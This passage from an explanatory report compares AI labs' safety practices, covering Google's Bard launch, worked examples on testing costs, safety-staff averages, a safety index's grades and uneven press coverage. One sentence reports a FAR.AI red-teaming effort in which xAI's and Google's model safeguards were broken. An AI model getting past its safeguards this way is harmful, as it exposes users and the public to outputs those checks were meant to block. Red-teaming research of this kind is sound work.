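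Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it to the public. In December 2022 its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had to move more cautiously than a small startup because it had more of a reputation to lose. But ChatGPT also threatened to take users away from Google's search engine, and advertising revenue with them, so Google released Bard in March 2023.

Suppose, using invented figures, that another week of testing has a 1 percent chance of catching a serious fault and costs $75 million in lost sales of the model. If the fault would cost an independent lab $5 billion, the week of testing is worth $50 million, so the lab launches. If it would cost Google $20 billion because customers would also stop trusting its other products, the week is worth $200 million, so Google keeps testing. But if the delay also drives $150 million of search business to a rival,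 waiting costs $225 million and Google launches too.

A wealthy parent company doesn't guarantee caution. Meta is also funded by advertising, and SpaceX has backed xAI since February 2026, yet the three labs with large parent companies received grades of C, D+ and F in July 2026. Anthropic, which has no parent company, scored highest.

Outsiders can't see what Google DeepMind spends on safety because Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models together with other central expenses. Safety work is also spread across DeepMind's AGI safety researchers, the Gemini Safety team and Google's trust and safety staff. A budget for Google DeepMind would therefore leave out some of this work, while a budget for Google as a whole would include a lot of ordinary content moderation. Google DeepMind also left the question about team size blank in its survey answers.

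In its other answers, Google DeepMind reported that an outside tester had more than three weeks of continuous access to Gemini 2.5 before launch. That compares well with most known periods at OpenAI and Anthropic, though the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came late. In 2026 Google DeepMind was the only one of the five labs to describe its safety framework as fully implemented. Anthropic and Meta said theirs were substantially implemented, and OpenAI said it was still working on it. However, a framework that demands less is easier to implement fully, and reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of top executives. The lab also acknowledged that it made minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and did not mention them in the model card.

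Google DeepMind's safety team grew by nearly 40 percent a year in 2023 and 2024, while OpenAI's long-range team was losing people. Even so, the two labs' scores on the index rose together.

### How new entrants lower the average

The average share of employees working on safety across the industry can fall even if no lab reduces its own share. If three labs each have 1,000 employees, 50 of whom work on safety, and two new labs of the same size arrive with five safety staff each, the average falls from 5% to 3.2%.

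| | Employees | Safety staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three older labs | 3,000 | 150 | 5% |
| Two new labs | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| All five | 5,000 | 160 | 3.2% |

The industry's safety share has fallen by more than a third, although the older labs have changed nothing and the total number of safety staff has risen. A reader who sees only the bottom row might conclude that the labs have lost interest in safety.

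The index's own averages show the effect.

| Average score | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies graded | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| The six companies graded every time | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The average score for all companies fell by 0.28 points between the last two editions. About two-fifths of that fall came from adding Mistral, a French company that scored 0.33. The average for the five frontier labs fell by only 0.08, entirely because of xAI. The average for the other four rose slightly, from 2.04 to 2.07.

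New entrants can also raise the average. Anthropic, which entered in 2021, has had the highest score in every edition. New entrants may also affect the older labs, since another competitor gives each of them more reason to hurry.

The risk to the public may depend more on the most careless lab than on the average one. Suppose three older labs each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and two new labs each have a 5 percent chance. Adding the new labs raises the chance of at least one disaster from 3 percent to about 12 percent, even if the older labs are as careful as before. Safeguards do differ a lot between companies. The research group FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four leading models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's held while xAI's and Google's failed.

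### Why OpenAI dominates the evidence

Reporters have examined OpenAI's compute pledge, its testing schedules and its exit agreements in far more detail than those of any other lab. ChatGPT made the company famous, and its nonprofit origins gave people a standard to hold it to. Current and former insiders then testified in Musk's lawsuit. In 2024, OpenAI also released many former employees from their promises not to criticise it, whereas the index's reviewers criticised Meta in 2026 for enforcing such an agreement.

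Timing also affects how much attention such news gets. Reports that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team came out on 18 November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, so they probably got little attention. OpenAI's closure of Superalignment six months later became one of the best-known events in the field.

Uneven press coverage can make similar labs look very different. If two labs each have ten serious safety failures a year, but the press learns of six at the first lab and only one at the second, the first will look worse. A reader would need to know how likely failures were to leak at each lab before concluding that it was.

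One partial remedy is to rely more on evidence collected in the same way from every lab, such as the index and METR's joint assessment of four labs in early 2026. OpenAI has ranked second on the index since July 2025, well ahead of Meta and xAI, although leaks alone would give a different impression. But the index's reviewers still depend on press reports for anything that companies keep quiet, so they can mark one lab down for a failure that went unnoticed at another.

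Press coverage can also change what a lab does. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the reviewers gave it credit for this. It had published the policy only after reporters exposed its restrictive exit terms. Labs that attract less scrutiny may have avoided some embarrassing stories, but they have also had less pressure to fix the problems behind them.
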